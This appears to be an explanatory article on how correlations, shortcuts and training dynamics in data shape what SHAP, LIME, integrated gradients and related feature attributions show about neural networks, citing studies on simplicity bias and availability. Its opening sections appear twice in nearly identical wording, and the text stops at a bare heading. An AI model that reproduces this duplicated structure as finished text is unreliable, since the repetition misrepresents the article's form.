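# How the structure of training data shapes what SHAP, LIME and other feature attributions show about neural networks

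## What does a feature attribution claim about a network?

Feature attribution methods explain a trained machine-learning model's prediction for one input by giving each feature of that input a score for its part in the output. A feature can be a single part of the input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, or a property computed from several parts, such as an object's colour. The two best-known methods are LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

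Attribution scores depend on the training data because the data determine which features the model learns to use, and because correlations among features affect how a method divides credit between them. People who read attributions often want to learn about the model, but many also want to learn about what the data describe, such as which genes matter for a disease or which habits lead to loan defaults. How well the scores support either kind of conclusion depends as much on the data as on the method.

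Here, a neural network is a function f with many adjustable parameters. Each training example pairs an input x with a known outcome, called the label, and training adjusts the parameters until f(x) is close to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that uses the age, existing conditions and other characteristics of critical-care patients to predict who will die. The examples come from a data-generating process, meaning the causes, chance and measurement steps that produced the inputs and labels. Training has access to that process only through the examples. If age is correlated with death in the records, the network can use the correlation whether age causes death, is a sign of something else, or is correlated with death only because of which patients the hospital admitted.

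In an example from the online textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000. The attribution divides the −€10,000 difference among the features: +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. The −€50,000 alone does not show that cat bans are associated with low prices in the data, or that the model's output would rise if the cat-ban entry changed.

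### Association, reliance and attribution

Association is a property of the data. A feature is associated with the label if knowing the feature helps to predict the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether a feature is informative on its own and whether it is informative once the other features are known. For example, a doctor with a panel of biomarkers might want to know which ones are associated with a disease and which are still worth measuring once the others are known, and these two lists can have very little in common.

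A trained model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Researchers often estimate it by shuffling the feature's values across the examples and recording how much the model's error rises. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such measures, describes them as quantifying reliance under one particular intervention and warns against treating them as general measures of statistical dependence.

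In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the features. They distinguish this from a feature's causal effect, which concerns what would happen after an outside intervention. Causal claims need assumptions about the data-generating process that users rarely state.

A small example, adapted from Ewald and colleagues, shows how the three differ. The feature x₁ is a standard normal variable, and the label equals x₁. The feature x₂ is x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training has produced the model f = x₁, which predicts the label perfectly.

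x₂ is very strongly associated with the label, with a correlation of about 0.995, but the model does not rely on x₂, because x₂ does not appear in f. The attribution to x₂ depends on the method. Interventional SHAP breaks the correlation between the features and gives x₂ no credit. Observational SHAP preserves the correlation and, for an input where both features equal 1, gives x₂ about 0.495 of the credit and x₁ about 0.505.

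In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index but still computed its attribution. Interventional SHAP gave it zero, while observational SHAP gave it a positive attribution, since it correlates with features the model did use. I would not call either result a miscalculation, because zero correctly describes the function and the positive attribution reflects the information body mass index carries about the function's inputs.

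## What does a feature attribution claim about a network?

Feature attribution methods explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, they score each feature of that input for its part in the model's output. A feature can be a single part of the input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, or a property computed from several parts, such as an object's colour. The two best-known methods are LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

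The scores depend on the training data because the data determine which features the model learns to use, and because correlations among the features affect how a method divides credit between them. Some people use attributions only to learn about the model, but many also want to learn about what the data describe, such as which genes matter for a disease. How well the scores support either kind of conclusion depends on the data as much as on the method.

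A neural network can be treated here as a function f with many adjustable parameters. Each training example pairs an input x with a known outcome, the label, and training adjusts the parameters until f(x) comes close to the label. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that uses the age, existing conditions and other characteristics of critical-care patients to predict who will die. The causes, chance and measurement steps that produced the inputs and labels are called the data-generating process. Training has access to that process only through the examples. If age is associated with death in the records, the network can use the pattern whether age is a cause of death, a sign of something else or linked to death only because of which patients the hospital admitted.

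The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives an example of an attribution. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000. The attribution divides the difference of −€10,000 among the features: +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. It does not follow from the −€50,000 alone that cat bans go with low prices in the data, or that the model's output would rise by €50,000 if the input were changed to allow cats.

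### Association, reliance and attribution

Association is a property of the data. A feature is associated with the label if knowing the feature helps predict the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of association. A feature may be informative on its own, or it may be informative to someone who already knows the other features. A doctor might want to know which biomarkers in a panel are associated with a disease and which are still worth measuring once the others are known, and these two lists can overlap very little.

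A trained model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Researchers often estimate it by shuffling the feature's values across the examples and recording how much the model's error rises. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such measures, describes them as measuring reliance under one particular intervention and distinguishes them from general measures of statistical dependence.

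In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into scores for each feature's contribution. They distinguish this from a feature's causal effect, which concerns what would happen after an outside intervention and requires assumptions about the data-generating process that users rarely state.

A small example, adapted from Ewald and colleagues, shows how the three differ. Let x₁ be a standard normal variable and let the label equal x₁. Let x₂ be x₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose training produces the model f = x₁, which predicts the label perfectly.

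x₂ is strongly associated with the label, with a correlation of about 0.995, but the model does not rely on it, because x₂ does not appear in f. The attribution to x₂ depends on the method. Interventional SHAP, which breaks the correlation between the features, gives x₂ zero credit. Observational SHAP preserves the correlation, and for an input where both features equal 1, it gives x₂ about 0.495 of the credit and x₁ about 0.505.

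In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used the records of 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality with a linear model based on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but still computed an attribution for it. Interventional SHAP gave it zero, while observational SHAP gave it a nonzero attribution because it correlates with features the model did use. Both values were calculated correctly. Zero is correct about the function, which doesn't use body mass index, and the nonzero value reflects the information body mass index provides about the function's inputs.

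Associations in the data do not determine which features a model relies on either. In the small example, the model f = x₂ would have a mean squared error of only 0.01, yet its reliance on the features would be the exact reverse of the first model's. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) shows this with 300 simulated data points, on which several classifiers all have low error but depend on the first feature to quite different degrees.

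A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the label. Ewald and colleagues simulated five features, of which x₁ and its near-exact copy x₂ were unrelated to the label, and fitted a linear model with interaction terms to 7,000 examples. The model explained over 99 percent of the variation in new data, but it included 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. In unshuffled data these two terms nearly cancel, so they barely affect the predictions. Shuffling x₁ alone stops them from cancelling, which raises the error and makes x₁ register as important.

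*HullProbe* (2026) shows that attribution scores can miss differences in how much networks rely on a feature. The researchers tinted ships' hulls red or blue so that the colour correlated with the label, then trained image classifiers with five procedures meant to weaken dependence on such cues. Under three attribution methods, the hull's share of the scores varied by at most 0.05 across the procedures. When the researchers flipped the hull's colour to test reliance directly, the effect on predictions varied by 0.27 across the same networks. Shares leave out the overall size of the scores, so the comparison applies mainly to heatmaps as people usually read them.

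According to *Feature salience* (2026), many developers and users assume that a strongly attributed feature must be informative about the label. The paper traces some of this assumption's appeal to a 2019 finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which the attribution map of a classifier that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. Inspection of the dataset showed that the watermark was specific to one class. Establishing that the classifier relied on the watermark also requires adding or removing it and observing the output.

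### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their scores

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players, and SHAP treats the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. It needs a value function v(S), a rule for what the model is taken to predict when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the score of feature i is

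φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, note how much the prediction moves when feature i arrives, and average that movement over all possible orders.

With two features there are only two orders, and each weight in the formula equals one half. Take the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, let the features be independent with averages of 1 and 4, and explain the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. For independent features, v(S) is simply the model's average output with the known features at their actual values:

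- With nothing known, v = 3·1 + 2·4 = 11.
- With only x₁ known, v = 3·2 + 2·4 = 14.
- With only x₂ known, v = 3·1 + 2·3 = 9.
- With both known, v = 3·2 + 2·3 = 12.

The score of x₁ is ½(14 − 11) + ½(12 − 9) = 3, and the score of x₂ is ½(9 − 11) + ½(12 − 14) = −2. They add up to 1, the difference between the prediction of 12 and the average prediction of 11. Lundberg and Lee show that for linear models with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which here gives 3(2 − 1) = 3 and 2(3 − 4) = −2.

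The score for x₂ is negative only because this input's x₂ is below average; raising x₂ would still raise the output. *Shapley Values* warns that the sign of a score does not indicate which way the prediction would move if the feature increased. The score also does not measure how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the feature.

Shapley values are appealing because no other scheme has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average. Two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. A feature that never changes v gets zero. The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for the separate games. All four properties concern v, however, which game theory does not specify. In the example of the noisy copy, x₂ never changes f, but under observational SHAP it does change v, so it gets credit without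 violating any of the four properties. Calculating the scores exactly requires summing over subsets of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read, and it doesn't use game theory. A second chapter of the same textbook, *LIME*, applies the method to a spam filter that gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99 percent probability of being spam.

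1. Perturb the input. LIME deletes words at random to make variants of the comment, and records the filter's output for each. In the chapter's sample, variants that keep "channel!" stay at 0.99 and variants without it drop to 0.17.
2. Weight the variants by closeness to the original. A variant that lacks one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86, and one that lacks three gets 0.57.
3. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted variants, with the presence or absence of each word as its inputs and a cap on how many words it may use. Its coefficients are the attribution. Here "channel!" gets 6.18, and the other words listed get zero.

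For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words, and for tables it draws new values for the columns, ignoring correlations between them. Ribeiro and colleagues require only that the simple model match the original near the chosen input, which they call local fidelity. They note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. Haufe and colleagues make a more basic objection, that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME ought to highlight, which leaves importance defined only by the algorithm's output.

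### Methods that look inside the network

SHAP and LIME can compute attributions using only the model's inputs and outputs. Other methods also use the network's internal structure, and three of them are common.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied plain gradients to image classifiers. This method scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. A large value means that changing that pixel slightly would change the output a lot.

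*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method averages the derivative of the network's output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each average by the feature's change from its baseline value, which gives scores that add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

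*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back one layer at a time. LRP divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, typically in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same at every layer.

Feature attribution methods measure different things, so they can give different scores for the same feature and all be correct, even on a well-understood model. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 simulated examples in which the label was x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, and x₂ had an average of 2. If the network fit this function perfectly, then for an input with x₂ = 2, the plain gradient would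 give x₂ a score of 1, because the output rises by one unit for each unit of x₂. Integrated gradients would give it a score of 2 with a baseline of zero, but 0 with a baseline at the average, because x₂ is already at its average.

Koenen and Wright argue that much of the apparent conflict between methods comes from differences in what their scores measure. The conflict is large, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction in a comparison of six methods on four tasks that Sarpong and Commey cite. In their survey, they conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a score means little until its user states them.

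### Four ways that features can relate to the label

The assumptions matter most when features depend on one another or act jointly. Four arrangements cover most of the difficult cases. Arrows in the diagrams below run from cause to effect.

**Redundant features.** In the standard case, the label depends on x₁, and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁ (label ← x₁ → x₂). Alone, x₂ predicts the label almost perfectly, but it adds nothing once x₁ is known. Waist circumference and body mass index overlap in a similar way because both measure body size. A network trained on redundant features can use either one or a blend, with hardly any difference in accuracy.

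A **confounded feature** x is associated with the label because a third factor z influences both (label ← z → x). In the watermark case, z could be the photographer, who chose to photograph horses and also stamped the pictures. The watermark does not cause the label, and the association lasts only as long as the pictures come from the same source. A network that relies on the watermark has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The noisy copy has the same diagram, with x₁ in place of z, but the common cause behind a confounded feature is usually missing from the inputs, so the network cannot use it directly.

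Age is a suppressor in an example from Haufe and colleagues. A disease affects blood pressure but has no connection with age, while blood pressure also rises with age. The diagram is label → x₁ ← x₂, where the label is disease, x₁ is blood pressure and x₂ is age. Age alone does not help predict who is ill, but it helps to interpret a blood-pressure reading, because a model can subtract the part due to age. Blood pressure is a collider, a variable with two causes, and the two causes become associated once its value is known.

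In the simplest numerical version, x₁ = label − x₂, so the model f = x₁ + x₂ predicts the label perfectly. Haufe and colleagues use this example to question what "using a feature" means. If we edit x₂ in the input and hold x₁ fixed, the output changes by the same amount as x₂, so the model relies fully on x₂. But if x₂ changes in the world, x₁ shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the output stays the same.

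**Features that matter only in combination.** Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be their product (x₁ → label ← x₂). The two features together determine the label, but knowing only one of them predicts it no better than chance. The perfect model, f = x₁x₂, relies on both features, since flipping the sign of either one flips the sign of the output. For the input (1, 1), the value function is 0 when neither feature is known, 0 when one is known and 1 when both are known. The feature added second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

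A suppressor and a feature of this last kind look alike in a simple statistical screen. On its own, neither is associated with the label, but each becomes informative once the other feature in its example is known, and an accurate model relies on both. Their causal roles differ, since x₁ and x₂ produce the label in the product example, whereas age does not influence the disease. A method that receives only the model and its inputs cannot recover this difference, because it lies in the data-generating process.

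## How do the training data decide which features a network relies on?

Most datasets contain several patterns that would each predict the label fairly well. In bird photographs, for example, both the bird and the background carry information about the species. Experiments have repeatedly shown that a network's reliance on a feature depends on both predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature alone indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. A highly available feature can displace a more predictive one, in which case even a perfectly accurate attribution would rank the less predictive feature higher.

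### Early findings on simplicity

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of objects whose colour, shape and texture they could vary separately. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the trained network's internal activations represented one clearly and the other much more weakly. The clearer one was the property that a linear classifier could already decode more accurately from an untrained network. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

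A network can represent a feature without using it, so Hermann and Lampinen ran a further experiment to measure use. Each input had 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one that requires combining digits, as in the product example in the previous section. The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. They tested the network's reliance on each feature using data in which the other carried no information about the label. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label in only 80 percent of examples. The training set had only 256 examples, and its small size matters to this result.

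*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) calls a feature simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, but six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature's axis.

One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 coordinates per input. The first was a simple feature that could predict the label with at most 95 percent accuracy, and the other 49 were seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95 percent accuracy on new data. Replacing the simple coordinate with random draws from its own distribution cut their accuracy to 50 percent, which is chance, while doing the same to the other 49 made no difference. The same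 networks reached 100 percent once Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, so they had enough capacity to learn from the others. Shah and colleagues also proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, training gives a simple coordinate a far larger weight than an equally predictive three-band one.

For a network like this, interventional SHAP would give the 49 perfect predictors practically no credit, but observational SHAP would give them some, as it gave some to body mass index in the mortality example.

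A network relies on some features more than others partly because the features it learns first shrink the error signal that drives training. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the network's output is f. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the size of an example's gradient with respect to f is 1/(1 + e^(yf)). This is about 0.5 at the start of training, when f is near zero, and falls below 0.007 once yf reaches 5. If a quickly learned feature has pushed yf that high, the example contributes almost nothing to learning slower features. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

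In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in two dimensions. No straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both dimensions. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal dimension. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation and a different optimiser did not make it use the other dimension.

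These studies did not settle how to define their central terms. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It was also hard to separate how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network learns it. *Gradient Starvation*, for instance, combines the two in its definition of a feature's "strength".

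### A generator with separate controls

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) makes that last criticism and introduces a data generator that controls predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, the shortcut feature z₁ and the core feature z₂. "Shortcut" here means only that z₁ is more available and less predictive than z₂.

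1. Choose the label y, which is +1 or −1, with equally many examples of each.
2. Draw z₁ and z₂ from a normal distribution that depends on the label. Their means are yμ₁ and yμ₂, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation within a class is σ.
3. Embed each feature in a space with many dimensions. Multiplying zᵢ by an amplification aᵢ and by a random direction uᵢ, a vector of length 1, gives the vector aᵢzᵢuᵢ.
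4. In experiments on nesting, pass this vector through a random network with a chosen number of layers. A trained network then has to undo those layers to recover zᵢ.
5. Add the two vectors to get the input x.

Step 2 alone sets predictivity. The best guess of the label from zᵢ alone is the sign of zᵢ, which is correct with probability Φ(μᵢ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04. Steps 3 and 4 set availability. Amplification doesn't change predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive constant keeps its sign. Amplification represents ordinary differences between features, such as a wider range of values or repetition across many parts of the input.

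Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut and the core feature have a correlation of 0.6 and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, respectively. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error for this distribution, predicts the label from the sign of β₁z₁ + β₂z₂, with weights proportional to μ₁ − σμ₂ and μ₂ − σμ₁. These are 0.27 and 0.66, so the core feature gets about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The classifier is right 90.7 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the core feature alone. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.78, its optimal weight would be almost zero, even though it would still match the label in 78 percent of examples. A feature's predictivity alone therefore doesn't determine its weight, even in the optimal classifier.

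For this reason Hermann and colleagues measure a network against the optimal classifier, which they obtain with a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis. Their measure of reliance differs from the usual one of changing a single feature and recording how the output moves. They present the trained network with 900 probe inputs that cover a 30-by-30 grid of values of z₁ and z₂, so that the correlation in the training data is absent, and record each predicted label ŷ. With ŷ coded as +1 or −1, reliance on the shortcut is

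reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z₁)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z₂)|.

A classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's. A positive value means that the network relies on the shortcut more than is optimal given the data's statistics.

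### Availability can outweigh predictivity

The main experiments used training sets of 3,200 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. The core feature's predictivity was 0.9, the correlation was 0.6, and there was no nesting. The default network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. It had eight layers of 128 units. Each result is an average over ten runs.

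When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one that was amplified more. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if the core feature was more predictive. This pattern persisted when Hermann and colleagues changed the correlation to 0.4 or 0.8. One network they display has a shortcut bias of 0.53.

The network's design also affected the bias. On a fixed dataset, in which the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification and a predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers. The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its summed input, mattered too. Networks with linear activations stayed relatively close to the optimal classifier, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. This was true of both ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and tanh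 units, which squash large values. Nesting the core feature more deeply had a similar effect to amplifying the shortcut. When the two features had equal amplification but the core feature sat behind additional random layers, networks relied more on the shallowly embedded shortcut than the optimal classifier did.

The same thing happens with the area an object covers in an image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour depended on z₁ and a square whose colour depended on z₂, and trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. When the two colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias increased with the size of the circle relative to the square. With a circle four times the size of the square, the bias remained even when the circle's colour was less predictive. Size carried no information about the label, so on a purely statistical account it should have no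 effect.

For a more natural test, they used Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. They held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 did better on test pictures where bird and background indicated the same label and worse on those where they conflicted. The optimal classifier was much less sensitive to the change. Portraits from CelebA gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

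These comparisons measure availability only indirectly, as the reliance that predictivity does not explain. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered the Waterbirds pictures directly. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, deleted patches of background or turned the background grey. The last two changes are better evidence because they leave the bird unchanged, whereas enlarging the bird alters the availability of both features. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also increased reliance on the bird, and attribution maps for two of the networks shifted from background to bird when the training birds were larger.

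### Why nonlinear networks depend on availability

Hermann and colleagues also derived the contrast between linear and ReLU networks mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x changes the network's output for x′. In a network with very many units per layer, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, and one can calculate the learned function from the kernel and the data. The calculation splits the function into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue, and training fits components with larger eigenvalues faster.

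To measure how availability affects the learned function, they multiply the amplification of feature i by a factor bᵢ and calculate how closely the resulting function matches the original. The sensitivity ζᵢ is the derivative of this match with respect to bᵢ, taken at bᵢ = 1. If the two features' sensitivities differ at some order of derivative, the lowest such order shows which feature has more influence.

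In a linear network the sensitivities are equal at every order, whatever the amplifications. In a ReLU network they are equal up to the eighth derivative. At the ninth, the difference is

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = C (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²),

where C is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean. If the features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut overtakes the core feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The formula is much more useful for the direction of the bias than for its size, given that the features differ only from the ninth derivative on.

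The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, and it needs two approximations. Hermann and colleagues replace the exact ReLU kernel with one based on a quadratic polynomial, and let the spread of each class shrink towards zero so that averages over a class become values at its mean.

The shrinking spread is the more important of these. In the experiments, each feature varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, and predictivity falls short of 100 percent only because the two classes overlap. With almost no spread there is almost no overlap, so both features classify nearly every example correctly. The μ in the formula then measures how far apart the classes lie, not how often a feature is wrong. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked their approximations by simulation, using the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples. But that check used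 a standard deviation of 0.01, with a mean of 1 for one feature and 0.1 or 10 for the other, so it is a much stronger test of the polynomial approximation than of the assumption that there is almost no spread.

### Shortcuts in linear networks

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-spread assumption risky because real data scatter widely. They conclude that linear networks learn shortcuts too, which seems to conflict with the earlier theorem.

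They treat the training data as a set of clusters of unequal size. In their version of Waterbirds, 95 percent of the waterbirds have a water background and 95 percent of the land birds have a land background, so pictures whose background matches their label form the large clusters. For a linear network, directions that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues. The training error along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−rλt), where r is the learning rate and t is time. If one eigenvalue is four times another, the error along the first direction falls to 2 percent of its initial value by the time the error along the second falls to 37 percent. This calculation uses squared error, so the difference in speed does not depend on the vanishing gradients that cause gradient starvation.

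A head start would not matter much if the slower directions eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues show that they need not. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other as seen from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

w = πm / (s² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and s² is the average variance within clusters. Consider two clusters that hold 90 and 10 percent of the examples, both with m = 3. If s = 1, the weights are 0.30 and 0.16. If s = 0.1, both are 0.33 to two decimal places. Cluster size affects the final function only when the examples scatter around their centres, and this scatter is exactly what the earlier proof removes.

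The two papers are compatible on linear networks because they address different questions. The weights in this formula belong to the linear function that best fits the training distribution. A linear network that learns them relies on the shortcut because most training examples support it. Hermann and colleagues count reliance on a feature as bias only when it exceeds that of an optimal classifier, and they attribute the excess to availability. An attribution that marks the background in a bird picture could reflect either the background's support in the training examples or its availability, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

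Lim and colleagues also examine an earlier explanation of shortcuts, in which cross-entropy training maximises the margin between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. SD, a remedy from *Gradient Starvation*, counteracts this by penalising large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the relative weights in a linear network approach those that squared error produced. Those weights still depend on cluster size, so controlling the margin does not remove the shortcut.

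For networks used in practice, the researchers propose measuring availability by how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel directions with the largest eigenvalues, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a "shortcut label" scored higher than the true label on Waterbirds and CelebA. The margins were small, averaging 0.018 and 0.026 over five runs with squared error. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so some alignment with that network's kernel was to be expected.

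This measure isolates availability less cleanly than the generator does. It rose when Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch added to pictures of digits, in line with the experiments on circles and squares, but it also rose when they made a shortcut more predictive. It failed in a variant of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network, trained from scratch, first learned to call every picture a land bird, since most were. The background scored lower than the true label throughout, yet the network's test predictions ended up matching the background more closely than the true label.

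They also trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animal's colour was a shortcut. A network that started from random parameters depended on colour. One pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, depended more on the animal itself, and the availability scores reversed accordingly. Availability therefore depends on both the data and the network at the start of training, so the same dataset can lead two networks to rely on different features.

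### The architecture and the amount of data

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares MLPs with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on features designed to be difficult. These parity features each consist of d binary digits, about half of which are relevant. A feature's value depends on whether the number of ones among its relevant digits is odd or even, so a network has to identify all the relevant digits before any of them becomes useful. The product of two features in the previous section is the smallest case. Paren lowers a feature's availability by adding digits and its predictivity by making it disagree with the label in a chosen share of examples.

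The transformers were better than the MLPs at learning features of low predictivity and worse at learning features of low availability. The MLPs learned long parity features well when these were reliable, and they improved steadily with more data, but they often memorised the training set when the features were noisy. With 8,000 training examples, the MLP could reliably learn a noiseless feature of 16 digits, and with 80,000 it could learn one of 22.

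Whether a network relies on a feature can depend on when training stops. With a fixed budget of 10,000 training steps, the transformer sometimes did worse with more data. It did best with 8,000 examples, and it failed on features longer than 10 digits when every batch contained fresh examples. With 80,000 examples and an 18-digit feature, it got only 50.6 percent of the training set right, so it had not yet learned the feature. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the same feature perfectly.

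The comparison between architectures is only loosely controlled. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and the two also differed in learning rate, regularisation and input format. Paren also uses test accuracy to infer which features a network learned, without changing the features one at a time. The results on the amount of data are more reliable because they compare each architecture with itself.

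Paren's experiments limit the claim that availability outweighs predictivity. In one experiment, the data contained two features. One was 8 digits long with a predictivity of 0.85, and Paren varied the length and predictivity of the other. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. Hermann and Lampinen's network had only 256 examples to learn its hard feature from, which may partly explain its preference for the easy one.

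A harder dataset combined five short features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one longer, perfect feature that completely determined the label. With 8,000 examples, the MLP and the transformer both classified about 99.9 percent of the training set correctly. But when the short features had four or six digits, neither network learned to use the perfect feature if it had ten or more digits. Fresh examples in every batch helped the MLP, but the transformer often did worse. A faithful attribution for a network that failed this way would give the perfect feature little or no credit, so a reader who used the scores to judge which features matter in the data would discard the feature that determines the label.

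## When the data allow several solutions, what decides the model and its attributions?

Training data can settle every prediction a model makes on them and still leave open which features the model relies on. The simplest case is a duplicated feature. Suppose the label equals x₁, and x₂ = x₁ in every training example, perhaps because two columns of a table record the same measurement. Then for any number k, the model

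f = (1 + k)x₁ − kx₂

predicts the label perfectly, because the terms with k cancel. Statisticians call such a problem underdetermined, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not help.

These models have different attributions. If both features average zero, interventional SHAP gives each feature its weight times its value, so the scores for the input (1, 1) are 1 + k and −k. With k = 0 they are (1, 0), with k = −0.5 they are (0.5, 0.5), and with k = 4 they are (5, −4). Each pair correctly describes its model, since raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed would raise the output by 1, 0.5 or 5, respectively. No training example shows which of these effects is right, because the two features are always equal. Observational SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for every k, because it evaluates the models only where the features are equal, and there the models all give the same output.

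### How gradient descent breaks the tie

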